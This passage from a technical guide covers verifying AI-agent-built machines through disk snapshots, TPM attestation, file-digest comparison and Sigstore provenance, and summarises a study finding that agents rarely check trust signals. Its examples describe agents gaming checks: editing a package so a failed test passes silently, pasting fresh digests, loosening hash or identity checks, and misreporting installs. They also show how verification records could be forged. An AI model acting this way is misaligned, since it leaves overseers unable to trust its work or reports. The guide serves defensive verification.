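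Some commercial products put the agent in its own virtual machine. *Chainloop Partners with Docker* (Liszka, 2026) announces a tool that records sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code as signed attestations, while Docker's software logs its decisions about which networks, files and credentials the agent may reach. According to the announcement, Chainloop runs inside the sandbox, so the virtual machine separates the agent from the host computer but not from the recorder. A buyer should ask whether the agent can reach the recorder or its credentials.

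### Inspecting a stopped disk

Receipts describe what happened during the setup, but many expectations concern what is on the machine now. An agent with root access can change what the package manager reports when someone logs in to check. On Ubuntu, that report comes largely from a text file, `/var/lib/dpkg/status`, which the agent can edit. The agent can also replace the program that reads the file.

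This can happen without any intent to deceive. Agents try many things to get past an error, and Debian and Ubuntu have a tool, equivs, that makes an empty package to satisfy a dependency. The package manager would then correctly list a package that contains nothing useful.

A verifier can avoid relying on the machine's own programs by reading its disk from outside. For a virtual machine, the procedure is roughly this:

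1. End the agent's session and cancel its credentials.
2. Stop the machine and take a snapshot, a copy of the disk at one moment, through a cloud account that the agent could never use.
3. Attach the copy to a separate, trusted machine in read-only mode.
4. List the files and compute their digests with the trusted machine's own tools, without running any program from the copy.
5. Store the results with the snapshot's identifier, so that everyone knows which disk they describe.

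The agent can't affect the tools that read the files, but it could have altered the files, including the package database. An inventory taken from the database alone would repeat any false entry, so the verifier needs to compare the files themselves with a list from another source.

How the machine stops makes a small difference, because an orderly shutdown may run scripts the agent left behind, and cutting the power can lose recent changes not yet written to disk. A cautious verifier can take one snapshot just before shutdown and another just after, and compare them.

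For a container, the host computer can do the same job. Docker can export a container's files from outside and list which ones differ from the starting image. The export leaves out attached storage volumes, where databases often keep their data. The agent must have no control over Docker, because in a standard installation controlling Docker amounts to controlling the host.

The method requires a few minutes of downtime and storage for one disk, which seems little for what it provides. Its main weakness is that it cannot check running software. The disk can show that PostgreSQL is installed and set to start on boot, but someone has to start a machine from it to see whether PostgreSQL starts.

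### Measuring a machine while it runs

A user who wants evidence about a running machine has to get it from the machine's own software, which might be compromised. Measured boot addresses this by starting to record evidence before any of that software runs.

In this field a measurement is a digest of some part of the system, such as a program or a settings file. As the computer starts, each program in the startup sequence measures the next one before handing over control. It stores the result in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a small security chip or, in a cloud virtual machine, a simulated one. The TPM keeps measurements in registers called PCRs. Software can't simply write a value of its choice into the PCRs that measured boot uses, but can only extend them:

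new PCR value = hash(old PCR value followed by the new measurement)

If the register starts at zero and the computer measures A and then B, the register holds hash(hash(0, A), B). A malicious program B can't erase its own measurement, because the computer recorded it before B ran, and nothing B adds later will restore the earlier value. Measuring B before A gives a different result.

Linux can continue this after startup with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measures files as programs use them. The kernel keeps a list of these measurements and normally extends PCR 10 with them, according to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation. The first entry summarizes PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the list to the startup sequence.

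A policy determines which files IMA measures. One common built-in policy covers programs that anyone runs and files that root reads. A Python module is usually a text file that Python reads, so if an ordinary user runs the invoice program, that policy may miss most of its 41 packages. IMA also lists only files used since the last restart, so a damaged package that nothing has opened yet won't appear.

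### Who measures and who compares

In remote attestation, a different machine checks the measurements. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines three roles. The Attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The Verifier checks that evidence against a policy. The Relying Party uses the Verifier's result to decide whether to trust the Attester. For the invoice reader, the Attester is the machine the agent set up, the Verifier is a program on a computer the agent never touched, and the Relying Party is whoever decides whether to process real invoices on the Attester.

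To check a machine, the Verifier sends a random number. The TPM returns a quote, a signed statement containing the current PCR values and that number, so nobody can reuse an old quote. The machine also sends its list of measurements. The Verifier then repeats the extend calculation along the list until the calculated digest matches the one in the quote, as the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* describes. If someone has deleted or changed an entry, the calculation won't reach the quoted digest. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete*, a machine may send only part of its list, but the remote verifier alone determines which part it needs.

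A match shows that the list is genuine. To decide whether the listed files are acceptable, the Verifier still needs reference values, which are the digests of known good versions. The publisher of the operating system image can supply them for the startup files, and a package archive can do so for its packages. Nobody publishes them for a library that the agent compiled on the spot or a settings file it wrote. For such files, the Verifier can only report an unknown digest, and a person has to look at the file. If the user takes the reference values from the agent's finished machine, the comparison has the same flaw as checking the machine against the output of `pip freeze`.

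### Build environments and trusted hardware

The SLSA Build levels assume that the build environment is intact. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, still a working draft, is meant to check this, and it relies on the same measurements and quotes. At its L1, the machine's boot image has signed provenance. At L2, the platform must also verify measurements of the machine before assigning it a build. The cloud provider's software makes those measurements, typically through a simulated TPM, so the user has to trust the provider. L3 reduces how much the user has to trust the provider by adding evidence from the physical hardware.

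In practice, L3 means running the build in a confidential virtual machine, according to a slightly older copy of SLSA's *Build Environment track*. Processors with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX technology encrypt the machine's memory and sign quotes with keys the manufacturer has certified. Even an administrator at the cloud company should be unable to read or change what runs inside the machine.

The draft has a large limitation for checking an agent, because at every level it trusts whatever software comes with the image or arrives while the machine is running, including everything the agent installs. The track can provide excellent evidence that the agent started from a clean Ubuntu machine, but almost none about the state in which the agent left it. Hardware-attested checks during a build are only a possible future L4. Rhodes and Kang similarly point out that code inside an enclave, a protected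 area in which hardware can confirm the code, can still take actions that nobody authorised.

Trusted hardware can also fail. The draft puts physical attacks out of scope, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Academic teams have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of the protection on Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and memory. In some of these attacks, the researchers recovered keys used to sign quotes. An attacker with such a key could produce a valid quote for an unprotected machine.

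An AI agent working through a terminal can't attach a device to a memory bus, so this is a minor worry for most setups. It matters when someone with physical access to the server has a reason to deceive the user, as a hosting company would if it sold confidential machines it didn't have.

### The gap between measurement and use

All this evidence describes the machine when it was collected, but the machine may have changed by the time the user relies on it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In SLSA's example, a platform checks an image's provenance, and then an attacker tampers with the machine while it starts.

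The environment can change for ordinary reasons after the evidence is collected. Ubuntu may install an automatic update an hour after the snapshot. A scheduled job that the agent created may run at midnight and reset the database password. The agent may see a failed test in its own log after the verifier has finished and go back to fix the problem.

The simplest precaution is to cut off the agent's access before collecting the evidence and never restore it. A stronger one is for the user to start the production machine from the same snapshot or container image that the verifier checked, identifying it by its digest or by an identifier the agent couldn't reassign. Scheduled jobs and automatic updates will still run, so the verifier has to look for them on the disk, and the user may want to switch off the updates or repeat the check after each one.

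### Choosing where to record

| Recording point | Cost | What the user must trust | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own list | Almost none | The agent | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong |
| Receipts signed by the harness | About 12 ms per response in Basu's test, plus storage for full outputs | The harness, its operator and the secrecy of its key | Changes by background processes, and whether a successful command did the right thing |
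| Receipts signed by services | About 0.45 ms each in Figuera's test, but services must first adopt the system | The services | Everything the agent does locally |
| A recorder on the same machine | Under 1.3 ms per action in Zhang's test | Everyone with root access, which may include the agent | Anything that happens after someone stops or alters the recorder |
| A hosted platform at Build L3 | Little for a user whose platform already offers it, but major work for the platform | The platform's operator | Unlisted dependencies and risky build commands |
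| A snapshot of the stopped disk | A few minutes of downtime and one disk copy | The cloud provider or host computer | Running services, memory and later changes |
| TPM measurements with a remote verifier | Setting up a policy and maintaining reference values | The TPM, or the provider that simulates it, and the startup software | Files outside the policy, and files with no reference value |
| A confidential virtual machine | Suitable hardware and more complex operation | The processor's maker and whoever has physical access | Software installed after startup |

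For the invoice machine, harness receipts with full outputs and one snapshot of the disk, taken after the machine is stopped, would probably be enough. The receipts can show whether the tests ran, and the snapshot gives the verifier files that the agent can no longer change. Remote attestation makes more sense for a company that keeps hundreds of machines running for months and wants to know when one of them changes. On a single new machine, much of the effort would go into finding reference values for files the agent had just created.

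## Comparing installed files and settings with a manifest

The snapshot of the invoice machine may hold a few hundred thousand files. Most of them came from packages that someone else published, so the verifier can compare them with the publisher's copies by computer and read only what is left over. The work goes in this order:

1. Resolve the manifest into an exact version and digest for every package.
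2. Check each download against its digest.
3. Compare the installed files with the files in those downloads.
4. List the files that no package owns.
5. Compare the program's source code with the commit the user named. (A commit is one saved version of a project in the version-control program Git.)
6. Compare the settings with their expected values.

### Resolving the manifest

Resolving a manifest means turning loose requirements, such as `pandas>=2.0`, into a lockfile. An installation guide from MLflow, an open-source machine-learning platform, does this with pip-compile, which expands a short list of direct dependencies into a complete list with a SHA-256 digest for each package.

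A lockfile can also list packages that a particular machine should not have. npm's *package-lock.json* documentation describes fields that record which operating systems and processors a package supports and whether it is optional. If the file has 43 entries and two are for Windows only, a Linux machine should have 41. The verifier should work out the expected number before looking at the machine.

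### Checking digests at download

By default, pip does nothing to detect tampering with the files it downloads, according to pip's *Secure installs*. It checks each file against a digest that the package index, PyPI, supplies with the download link, but this only guards against accidental damage, because someone who could replace a file on the index could probably replace its digest too. Specifying an exact version still means trusting the index, according to pip's *Repeatable Installs*, although PyPI doesn't allow a package to change without a new version number.

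pip's hash-checking mode, turned on with `--require-hashes`, compares downloads with digests in the user's requirements file. pip refuses to install any package, direct or indirect, unless the file gives its exact version and a digest. A single digest in the file also turns the mode on for every package, but pip 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes`, which limits the check to packages with digests. An agent stuck on a missing digest has a reason to use that option, so the verifier should search the harness's log for it.

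An agent can also make the check meaningless without switching it off. When a digest is missing from the requirements file, pip shows the digest of the file it just downloaded. If the agent pastes that value in, the next attempt will pass, whatever the downloaded file contains. The verifier should therefore use the copy of the requirements file that the user stored before the setup.

Hash-checking mode doesn't check the digests of packages that are already there, so the installation needs to start in an empty environment.

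npm's lockfile has an `integrity` value for each package, usually a SHA-512 digest of the archive that npm unpacked. For a package fetched with Git, the documentation gives the commit identifier instead.

A digest identifies the exact contents of a container image. A name such as `python:3.12` is only a tag, which the publisher can move to a new image at any time. The digest is a hash of a short document that lists the digests of the image's settings and of its layers, the archives that hold its files. Docker checks the settings and layers against these digests as it downloads them.

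### Checking the installed files

A digest in a lockfile usually covers a whole archive, which the installer unpacks into many files. After installation, no file on the disk matches that digest unless the archive is still cached, so the verifier needs digests for the individual files.

Python packages usually have them in a file called RECORD. Each line gives a file's path, digest and size, as in this one from a sample in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Recording installed projects*:

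`blib2to3/__init__.py,sha256=9_8wL9Scv8_Cs8HJyJHGvx1vwXErsuvlsAqNZLcJQR0,8`

The guide makes RECORD optional. It also allows blank digests, which are common for RECORD itself and for .pyc files, the compiled copies that Python makes so programs load faster. Python may run a .pyc file instead of the source file beside it, so someone could change the program's behaviour by altering the .pyc file while every source file still matched its digest. The easiest remedy is to delete the .pyc files from the copy that will be used, and Python will make new ones.

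The usual tools differ in what they compare and in where they keep the values they compare against:

| Check | What it compares | What it skips | Where the reference is, and who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip's hash-checking mode | Each downloaded archive | Packages already present, and any change after installation | The requirements file; anyone who can edit it |
| Python's RECORD files | Size and digest of each file in a package | Files with blank digests, and packages with no RECORD | The package's own folder; the agent |
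| npm's `integrity` values | Each downloaded archive | Any change after unpacking | `package-lock.json`; the agent, unless the user kept a copy |
| `dpkg --verify` (Ubuntu, Debian) | MD5 digest of each file's contents | Owners, nearly all permissions, and files with no stored digest | `/var/lib/dpkg`; anyone with root access |
| `rpm -V` (Red Hat, Fedora) | Digest, size, type, permissions, owner and group | Files that no package owns | The RPM database; anyone with root access |
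| Git | Contents of tracked files, and whether they are executable | Owners, and ignored files unless asked | The project's `.git` folder; the agent |
| Container image digest | The image's layers and settings | Changes since the container started, and attached storage | Wherever the user wrote it down |

On Ubuntu, debsums is an alternative to `dpkg --verify`. It skips configuration files unless the user adds an option, according to Debian's *DEBSUMS(1)* manual page. It can also list packages that have no stored digests. A verifier should request this list, because a tool with nothing to compare will report no differences.

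Most of these references are stored on the machine being inspected. The manual page *deb-md5sums(5)* says that Debian's stored digests are "not for any kind of security purpose". Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest, but an agent with root access wouldn't need to. OnWorks' *Auditing Packages with dpkg --verify* points out that an intruder can put the altered file's digest in the list. These commands are good at finding accidental damage and edits that nobody tried to hide, so they will often be enough to check a setup by an agent that was only careless.

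A more reliable method is to fetch the packages again on a trusted machine. For each Python package, the verifier:

1. downloads the archive named in the lockfile
2. confirms that its digest matches the user's copy of the lockfile
3. unpacks it without running anything from it
4. computes the digest of each file
5. compares these digests with those of the files on the copied disk

The same method works for npm and Ubuntu packages. For Ubuntu, the reference digest for each package comes from the archive's signed index. It's best to save the packages on the day of the setup, because Ubuntu's main archive removes versions once newer ones replace them.

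On RPM systems, `rpm -Vp` compares installed files with an original package file. A Red Hat guide reproduced by Linuxtopia recommends it when the user suspects that the local database is corrupt. The rpm manual published by Ubuntu describes a `--root` option that applies a command to another directory, such as a mounted disk copy. But with `--root` alone, rpm still relies on the database in that directory, which the agent could have edited.

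This method doesn't work well for packages compiled from source on the machine. In hash-checking mode, pip can reuse a package it compiled earlier, but it checks the digest of the original source archive, so a match doesn't verify the compiled files. The option `--only-binary :all:` avoids this problem by making pip refuse source archives, which also stops it from running their build code. However, some packages are available only as source archives.

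### Files that no package owns

Comparing every package with its archive still misses files that belong to no package. To find them, the verifier lists all the files on the disk and crosses off those that appear in a package's file list. The package file lists should come from the freshly downloaded archives, because the agent could have added a line to a RECORD file on the machine.

The result is usually long, and most of it is harmless. Logs, caches, database files, user accounts' files and security keys generated for that machine all belong to no package. The verifier can start with places from which the system loads or starts programs:

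- folders of Python and Node packages
- `/usr/local`, where software compiled by hand usually goes
- folders of system libraries and commands
- service files and scheduled jobs
- shell startup files

On Ubuntu, two paths can also lead to the same file, as `/bin/ls` and `/usr/bin/ls` do. A comparison that ignores this can report hundreds of system files as belonging to no package.

### A ten-file example

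Suppose one of the invoice program's 41 packages is invoicetext 2.1.0, which finds totals in scanned text. The package and the shortened digests in the list below are invented. To keep it short, the list leaves out .pyc files and the one-line file in which pip records its own name. A wheel is Python's usual archive format for a package that is ready to install.

| File | Digest in the wheel | Digest on the disk | Result |
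|---|---|---|---|
| `invoicetext/__init__.py` | 9c41 | 9c41 | Match |
| `invoicetext/reader.py` | 07be | 07be | Match |
| `invoicetext/totals.py` | 5d20 | e81a | Different |
| `invoicetext/currency.py` | b3f7 | b3f7 | Match |
| `invoicetext/dates.py` | 2a96 | 2a96 | Match |
| `invoicetext/layouts.json` | f015 | f015 | Match |
| `invoicetext-2.1.0.dist-info/METADATA` | 84cc | 84cc | Match |
| `invoicetext-2.1.0.dist-info/WHEEL` | 3e7b | 3e7b | Match |
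| `invoicetext-2.1.0.dist-info/RECORD` | 66d4 | 1fa9 | Different |
| `local_paths.pth` | None | c07e | Unowned |

The installed RECORD should differ from the wheel's copy, because pip writes a new one during installation and adds lines for the files it creates. To check that this explains every difference, the verifier installs the same wheel on a clean machine, using the same pip version, command and folder. If the RECORD produced there is identical to the one being checked, pip's changes account for the differences.

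In this example, the local RECORD on the invoice machine still has the publisher's digest for `totals.py`, so a check against it would also have caught the change. If the agent had updated that digest after editing the file, the local check would have passed, and only the comparison with the wheel would have found the problem.

The clean installation produces the publisher's version of `totals.py`, so pip did not cause that difference. The verifier compares the two versions and finds one changed line. The original stops with an error if it can't find a total, whereas the edited version returns zero. The harness's log shows the agent making this edit just after a failed test. The machine will now record unreadable invoices as £0.00 without warning, although `pip freeze` still lists invoicetext 2.1.0.

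The user might want to keep an edit of this kind if, for example, it fixed an incompatibility with a newer library. The user would then save the edit as a separate patch and add the new digest to the manifest, so that the edited file passes the next check.

`local_paths.pth` isn't in any package's list, and the clean installation doesn't create it. Python reads .pth files in its package folder each time it starts. It adds the folders they name to the places it searches for modules, and it runs any line that begins with `import`. This file names `/home/agent/scratch`, so the invoice program can now load code from a folder that the manifest doesn't mention. The verifier needs to read that folder's contents too.

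File timestamps can help find the command that made a change, but they are only a hint because any program can set them. Comparing the files with those from a clean installation gives much better evidence, except for files that differ with each installation, such as randomly generated keys.

### How much SBOM tools miss

A verifier can use a scanner that produces a software bill of materials (SBOM) instead of listing files by hand. However, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes the output of these scanners as often incomplete and inconsistent.

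A longer list of components can be less accurate than a shorter one and still miss more of the real components. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the output of four tools with lists of the correct components for Python, Java and JavaScript projects. In Python and Java, GitHub's tool listed more components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's had higher precision (the share of listed components that are correct) and higher recall (the share of correct components that are listed). For example, suppose one tool lists 60 components for the invoice program, and 30 of them are among the 41 real ones. Another lists 40, and 36 are real. The longer list has 50% precision and 73% recall, while the shorter one has 90% precision and 88% recall.

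Even when a tool finds a package, it often gets the details wrong. In the Python tests of *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), the GitHub tool gh-sbom had 66.6% accuracy on package versions. The tools tested did poorly on suppliers and licences.

Manually installed software is even harder to detect. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a public library of container images. The analysis found that 51% of the images contained at least one manually installed package, and that prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. Agents often download a program directly or compile it when the package manager fails, so the machines they set up probably contain a lot of manually installed software.

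Many accuracy tests would not reveal this weakness. According to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), earlier evaluations mostly counted only components that package managers list. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) used lockfiles as the correct answer when it tested two popular scanners, Syft and Trivy. That is a reasonable way to test how well a scanner reads a project's declared dependencies, but a high score doesn't mean the scanner can find what is on a disk.

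Many scanners get their package lists from metadata files in a project's folder, including the lockfile. If the verifier runs one of these scanners on the invoice program's folder and compares the result with the lockfile, the two may match even if the agent installed nothing. The verifier can check for this by running the scanner before the setup begins. If the scanner already lists 41 packages, it is reading the lockfile.

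### Comparing the source code with the pinned commit

The invoice program's own code comes from a Git repository, so its reference is a commit. Git computes a commit's 40-character identifier from data that includes a digest covering the names and contents of all tracked files. If the user wrote down the identifier before the setup, the verifier can fetch that commit on a trusted machine and compare it with the installed folder.

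A shortcut is to run `git status` in the agent's copy, which lists changed and untracked files. By default it omits files that the project has set Git to ignore, which often include settings files and local builds. Anyone who can write to the `.git` folder can also set flags that make Git treat a file as unchanged. Comparing folders on two machines, however, can show harmless differences in line endings if Git is set to convert them.

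Coding agents can install add-ons, called plugins, from online marketplaces. A marketplace can review a plugin's code at one commit and pin that commit, which tells the installer to use it instead of the newest one, so that later changes don't reach users. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned commit but never verified that the files on disk came from it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request lead to other code, and the agent would still report a clean installation at the pinned commit.

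The missing step was a comparison after the checkout, the operation in which Git puts a commit's files on the disk:

commit that the files on disk came from = pinned commit; otherwise stop

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix. AIR argues that the agents' developers had to make it, because the agent uses the pin to get the files and a marketplace can't fully protect users from the outside.

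The vendors responded differently, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026):

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, though the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, with a changelog entry; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported, and none in the changelog when Digital Matters compared vendor pages on 27 September |
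| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the program |

The agents' reports of a clean installation were wrong because they described the request instead of the result. A setup report has the same weakness if it takes the commit from the agent's own `git checkout` command. The comparison that fixes Plugin4Shell is only a minimum check for a setup, because it identifies the commit at checkout, and the verifier has to compare the files to detect any edits the agent makes afterward.

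A plugin's behavior can change even when the installed commit is correct. Red Hat Developer (2026) gives the example of a plugin that connects the agent to a remote server providing tools. The server's owner can change its responses without any commit or review. A manifest can record a remote service's address and, if the service offers one, a fixed version, but local digests can't show what the service will return later.

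### Comparing settings

Digests are of limited use for checking settings. Adding a comment to a settings file changes its digest but not the settings, and two files with the right digests can combine to produce the wrong value. Comparing the values themselves is better, where possible by reading them from the running program, which requires starting a machine from the snapshot.

For example, the user may expect PostgreSQL to accept connections only from the local machine. The file `postgresql.conf` may specify this, but `postgresql.auto.conf` overrides it, and options given when the server starts can override both. The command `SHOW listen_addresses` shows the value the server is using. `pg_settings` also shows where each value came from and whether a change is waiting for a restart. If one is, the database may behave correctly during the check and differently after the next restart.

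Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, such as the address of a database. Each running program has its own set. If the agent sets `DATABASE_URL` in its terminal, the invoice program will work when the agent runs it there. But if the program is later started as a background service, it won't have the value unless the agent also put it in the service's settings. This is a common reason a setup passes the agent's own test but fails for the user. On Linux, root can read the variables a program started with from `/proc/<process number>/environ`.

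Passwords should not go in the manifest, even as digests, because an attacker can guess a short password and check the guess against the digest. The verifier can instead test whether the login works.

Service files define which programs Ubuntu starts and how. A package supplies the main file, but small override files elsewhere can change individual lines, so comparing the main file with the package isn't enough. The command `systemctl cat` prints the file with its overrides. Whether a service is "enabled" (set to start at boot) is separate from whether it is "active" (running now). In Ubuntu's PostgreSQL package, the `postgresql` service only groups the actual database services and can be active when no database is running, so an agent can read its status correctly and still be wrong to report that "PostgreSQL is running".

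Drivers matter mainly on machines with graphics processors. NVIDIA's driver has one part that runs inside the kernel and another in ordinary library files. An update can replace both on disk while the old kernel part stays in memory, and programs that use the driver then fail until someone restarts the machine. The package list will show the new version, but `/proc/driver/nvidia/version` shows the one in use. NVIDIA's status command, `nvidia-smi`, also prints a version number for CUDA, the company's software for computing on its processors. This is the newest version the driver supports, and it appears even if no CUDA development tools are installed.

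### Changes after the check

Drift is what administrators call gradual change in a machine's files and settings. To detect it, the verifier stores the approved machine's digests and settings elsewhere and later repeats the comparison against them. *Package Related Commands, Integrity Check* says debsums is of limited use for security and names AIDE, Samhain and Tripwire for periodic checks.

The hard part is telling expected changes from unexpected ones, and package versions help. If Ubuntu has updated a library, its version and files will both have changed, and the new files should match the new package. If a file has changed but the package's version hasn't, someone or something edited the file, and the verifier should find out why. The 41 Python packages on the invoice machine shouldn't change until someone approves a new lockfile.

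## Checking who built and published the software

A file on the invoice machine can match the archive in the registry exactly and still be malicious, if an attacker put that archive there. The digest in the lockfile doesn't protect against this, because it came from whatever the registry offered when the lockfile was made. Provenance partly addresses the problem by linking the archive to a source repository and a builder. Checking it is most useful when the user first accepts a version into the lockfile. After that, comparing digests is enough.

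### Signing with Sigstore

A developer who signs releases with one key for years has to protect that key for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, uses temporary keys tied to an identity that someone else has checked. If a package's build runs on GitHub, signing works like this:

1. GitHub gives the build job an identity token, a short-lived signed message that identifies the repository and the workflow (the file of commands that GitHub is running).
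2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the provenance record and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, stores an entry for the signature with the time.

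The certificate has expired by the time anyone installs the package, but the log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The log is also designed to make entries hard to remove or change unnoticed, so the evidence remains even if the registry deletes the package.

Getting a certificate takes only a GitHub account or one of a few other logins, so an attacker can get one as easily as a developer can.

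### What a provenance record contains

Most provenance records use in-toto, a standard format for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is the file it describes, and a type, such as provenance or SBOM. The rest depends on the type, and for provenance SLSA defines the fields. Here is what a record might contain for invoicetext 2.1.0, the invented package from the file comparison:

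| Part | Example | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `invoicetext-2.1.0-py3-none-any.whl`, with its SHA-256 digest | Ties the record to one exact file |
| Builder | A GitHub-hosted build machine | Identifies the platform that has to be trustworthy |
| Source | Repository `invoicetext/invoicetext`, tag `v2.1.0` | Shows where the code came from |
| Parameters | Workflow file `release.yml` | Shows what the platform was asked to run |
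| Resolved inputs | The exact commit, and sometimes other files the build fetched | Lets someone inspect the code or repeat the build |

GitHub's records have no separate field for the source. They list the repository and tag under the parameters and the commit under the resolved inputs.

The certificate repeats some of this information, including the repository, and its copy is more reliable. Fulcio takes that copy from GitHub's token, whereas a build job on a weaker platform may be able to influence the statement's contents. A careful verifier checks that the certificate and the statement agree.

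### The check, step by step

Before looking at any record, the user writes down the expected repository, workflow, tag pattern and builder for each package. These should come from the project's own website or documentation. The verifier then works on a trusted machine:

1. Compute the digest of the downloaded file and look for it in the statement's subject. If it isn't there, the statement is about some other file.
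2. Verify the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirm that the statement is provenance and not, for example, an SBOM.
3. Compare the identity in the certificate with the expected repository, workflow and tag.
4. Compare the builder and the remaining parameters with the expectation. An unexpected parameter is a reason to stop, since it may have changed what the build did.
5. Accept the file only if every comparison succeeds.

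Suppose a stranger adds malware to invoicetext, builds it on GitHub in a repository called `fastmirror/invoicetext`, and gets the result, with the stranger's own genuine signature, onto a download site that the agent uses.

| Check | The project's release | The stranger's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Digest matches the statement | Yes | Yes |
| Signature, certificate and log entry are valid | Yes | Yes |
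| Repository is `invoicetext/invoicetext` | Yes | No |
| Workflow is `release.yml`, and the tag is `v2.1.0` | Yes | Yes |
| Builder is a GitHub-hosted machine | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

A verifier who stopped after the second row would accept both files. This mistake is easy to make with command-line tools. Sigstore's tool, cosign, requires an expected identity but accepts a pattern instead, and the pattern `.*` matches every identity. An agent that can't get a check to pass may well use it.

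The user also needs to repeat the check for each of the 41 packages. In SLSA, a package's level is independent of its dependencies' levels, so excellent provenance for the invoice program would not establish where invoicetext came from.

### What registries support

npm and PyPI both offer trusted publishing, in which a developer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. The workflow then proves its identity with a short-lived token, and nobody has to store a long-lived password for the registry. On npm, trusted publishing also creates provenance automatically, although GitHub (2025), which owns npm, excludes packages with private source repositories.

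| Service | What it offers | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Automatic provenance for trusted publishing from GitHub's and GitLab's hosted machines; `npm audit signatures` checks the records | Compare the repository with the expected one, which that command doesn't do |
| PyPI | Attestations in the in-toto format, which PyPI checks at upload | Run a separate tool such as pypi-attestations. Many records contain only the file's digest and the publisher's identity, with no build details |
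| GitHub | Signed attestations for any file that a workflow builds | Run `gh attestation verify` with the expected repository |
| Container registries | Storage for attestations alongside the image | Verify the signature and identity. Docker's build tool attaches provenance by default but doesn't sign it |

npm's options have grown recently. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a package can now have several trusted publishers, so developers no longer need to keep an old-style token for their test releases. npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it, and approval is now possible only after a malware scan.

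These protections are voluntary, and InfoQ (2026) describes the adoption of staged and trusted publishing as uneven. Attestations are very rare in research software. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) reports on 30 hand-checked projects in supercomputing and quantum computing. One had an attestation, two had signed releases and none had an SBOM. This sample is weak evidence about popular web libraries. For a particular setup, what matters is the share of packages in its own lockfile that have attestations. In a JavaScript project, `npm audit signatures` prints the number that do.

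### Packages with no attestation

Refusing every package without an attestation would make most setups impossible, and accepting them all silently would let an attacker avoid the check by leaving the attestation out. A workable rule treats them according to their history:

- If earlier versions had attestations, or the developers say that their releases do, reject the new version until someone finds out why it has none.
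- If the package has never had them, install only the version and digest in the lockfile that the user reviewed, and choose a version that has been public for at least a week. Record its origin as unverified, not as passed.
- If such a package will also handle passwords or run as root, have someone read its source or rebuild it first.

The one-week wait gives other people time to find malware, which they often do within hours. It also delays security fixes, so the user may want to make exceptions for those.

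### Whether agents make these checks themselves

Agents could in principle do all this before installing anything. Shan tested whether they do, in an audit whose plan was fixed and deposited before the first trial.

Shan chose six research projects by a seeded random draw, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing, and made nine copies of each:

- one unmodified copy
- four copies that each had one trust signal: an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation, or a file listing the project's official channels
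- two copies with a signature or attestation from the wrong identity
- one copy with all four signals
- one copy that reproduced contradictions in the project's own metadata

Three models then had to install the project: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small open model that ran on a laptop-class computer. Each worked in two harnesses. One required approval before every command, and a script always gave it. Shan scored the 1,920 trials from the containers' logs and ignored the assistants' own reports of their work.

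In nine trials (0.5%), the assistant opened a trust signal before it installed the software or the session ended. It did not run a verification command in any of the nine. Adding signals made no measurable difference. Assistants opened one in 8 of the 1,344 trials where valid or wrongly signed material was present, and in none of the 384 trials with the unmodified copy. The approval step didn't help either. Three of the nine cases occurred in the harness with that step and six in the harness without it.

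The 0.5% figure is somewhat unfair to stronger models, because the small local model accounts for 1,200 of the trials and usually finished in two turns, before it could have found much. All nine cases came from Sonnet, which opened a signal in 2.5% of its 360 trials. Three of those nine sessions ended without an installation. No model checked any signal, including the ones Sonnet opened. The copies with a wrong identity therefore could not be used to test whether assistants notice one, because no assistant reached the step where the difference would show.

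Shan also ran a smaller, exploratory set of trials on more capable models, using only the unmodified copy and the copy with all four signals. Claude Fable 5 opened a signal in none of its 50 trials, GPT-5.6 in none of 72, and Kimi K2.6 in one of 72. Fable 5 cost about a dollar per trial, roughly 70 times as much as Flash-Lite. With only 50 trials, Fable 5's true rate of opening a signal could still be as high as 7%.

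Shan concludes that the harness has to do the checking, since neither the model nor the approval prompt did. The trials support the claim about the model and the prompt better than the claim about the harness, because neither harness had a verification step. Nobody has yet shown how well such a step works in this setting. Shan also didn't test the simplest alternative, telling the assistant to verify signatures.

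The conditions were unusual in other ways. The assistants installed from a local copy of the source rather than by name from a registry, where an attestation would be easier to look up. The containers had no network access and only the packages that pip needs to start an installation, so an assistant that tried to check a signature may have lacked the tools. Most of the installation commands failed because dependencies were missing. An assistant on an ordinary machine might behave differently, though these limits do little to explain why so few assistants opened the files they already had.

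The recommendation to use the harness still seems right, whatever the exact rate is. Once someone has written down the expected identity, the check requires no judgement, so an ordinary program can do it the same way every time. An agent told to verify may forget, or may report a check it never ran. The harness can intercept each installation command, work out which packages it would fetch, check their provenance against a file the agent can't edit, and refuse the command if a comparison fails. It then stores the result with its other receipts.

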